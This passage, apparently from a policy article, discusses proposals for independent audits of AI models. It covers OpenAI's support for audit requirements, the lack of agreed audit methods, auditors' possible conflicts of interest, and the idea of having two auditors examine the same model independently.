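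Some of the companies that outside audits would cover support them. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive endorsed compulsory audits. Large companies sometimes favour rules that smaller rivals can't afford, but the July version of the measure required annual audits only of developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years.

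A bigger difficulty is that auditors don't yet have agreed methods. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework and found that its audits and tests for severe risks relied on methods "that do not yet exist". An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises, but may not be able to tell whether the model is safe. Auditors may also go easy on the companies that pay them. The Federation of American Scientists would instead have federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, assess models for the government.

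The auditors the six companies have promised to hire could provide an early test of these ideas. If each auditor chooses its own method, the results will be hard to compare. Officials could ask every auditor to also run a common set of tests, and have two auditors examine the same model independently. If the two disagreed, officials would know the method needed work before anyone relied on it to approve a release.
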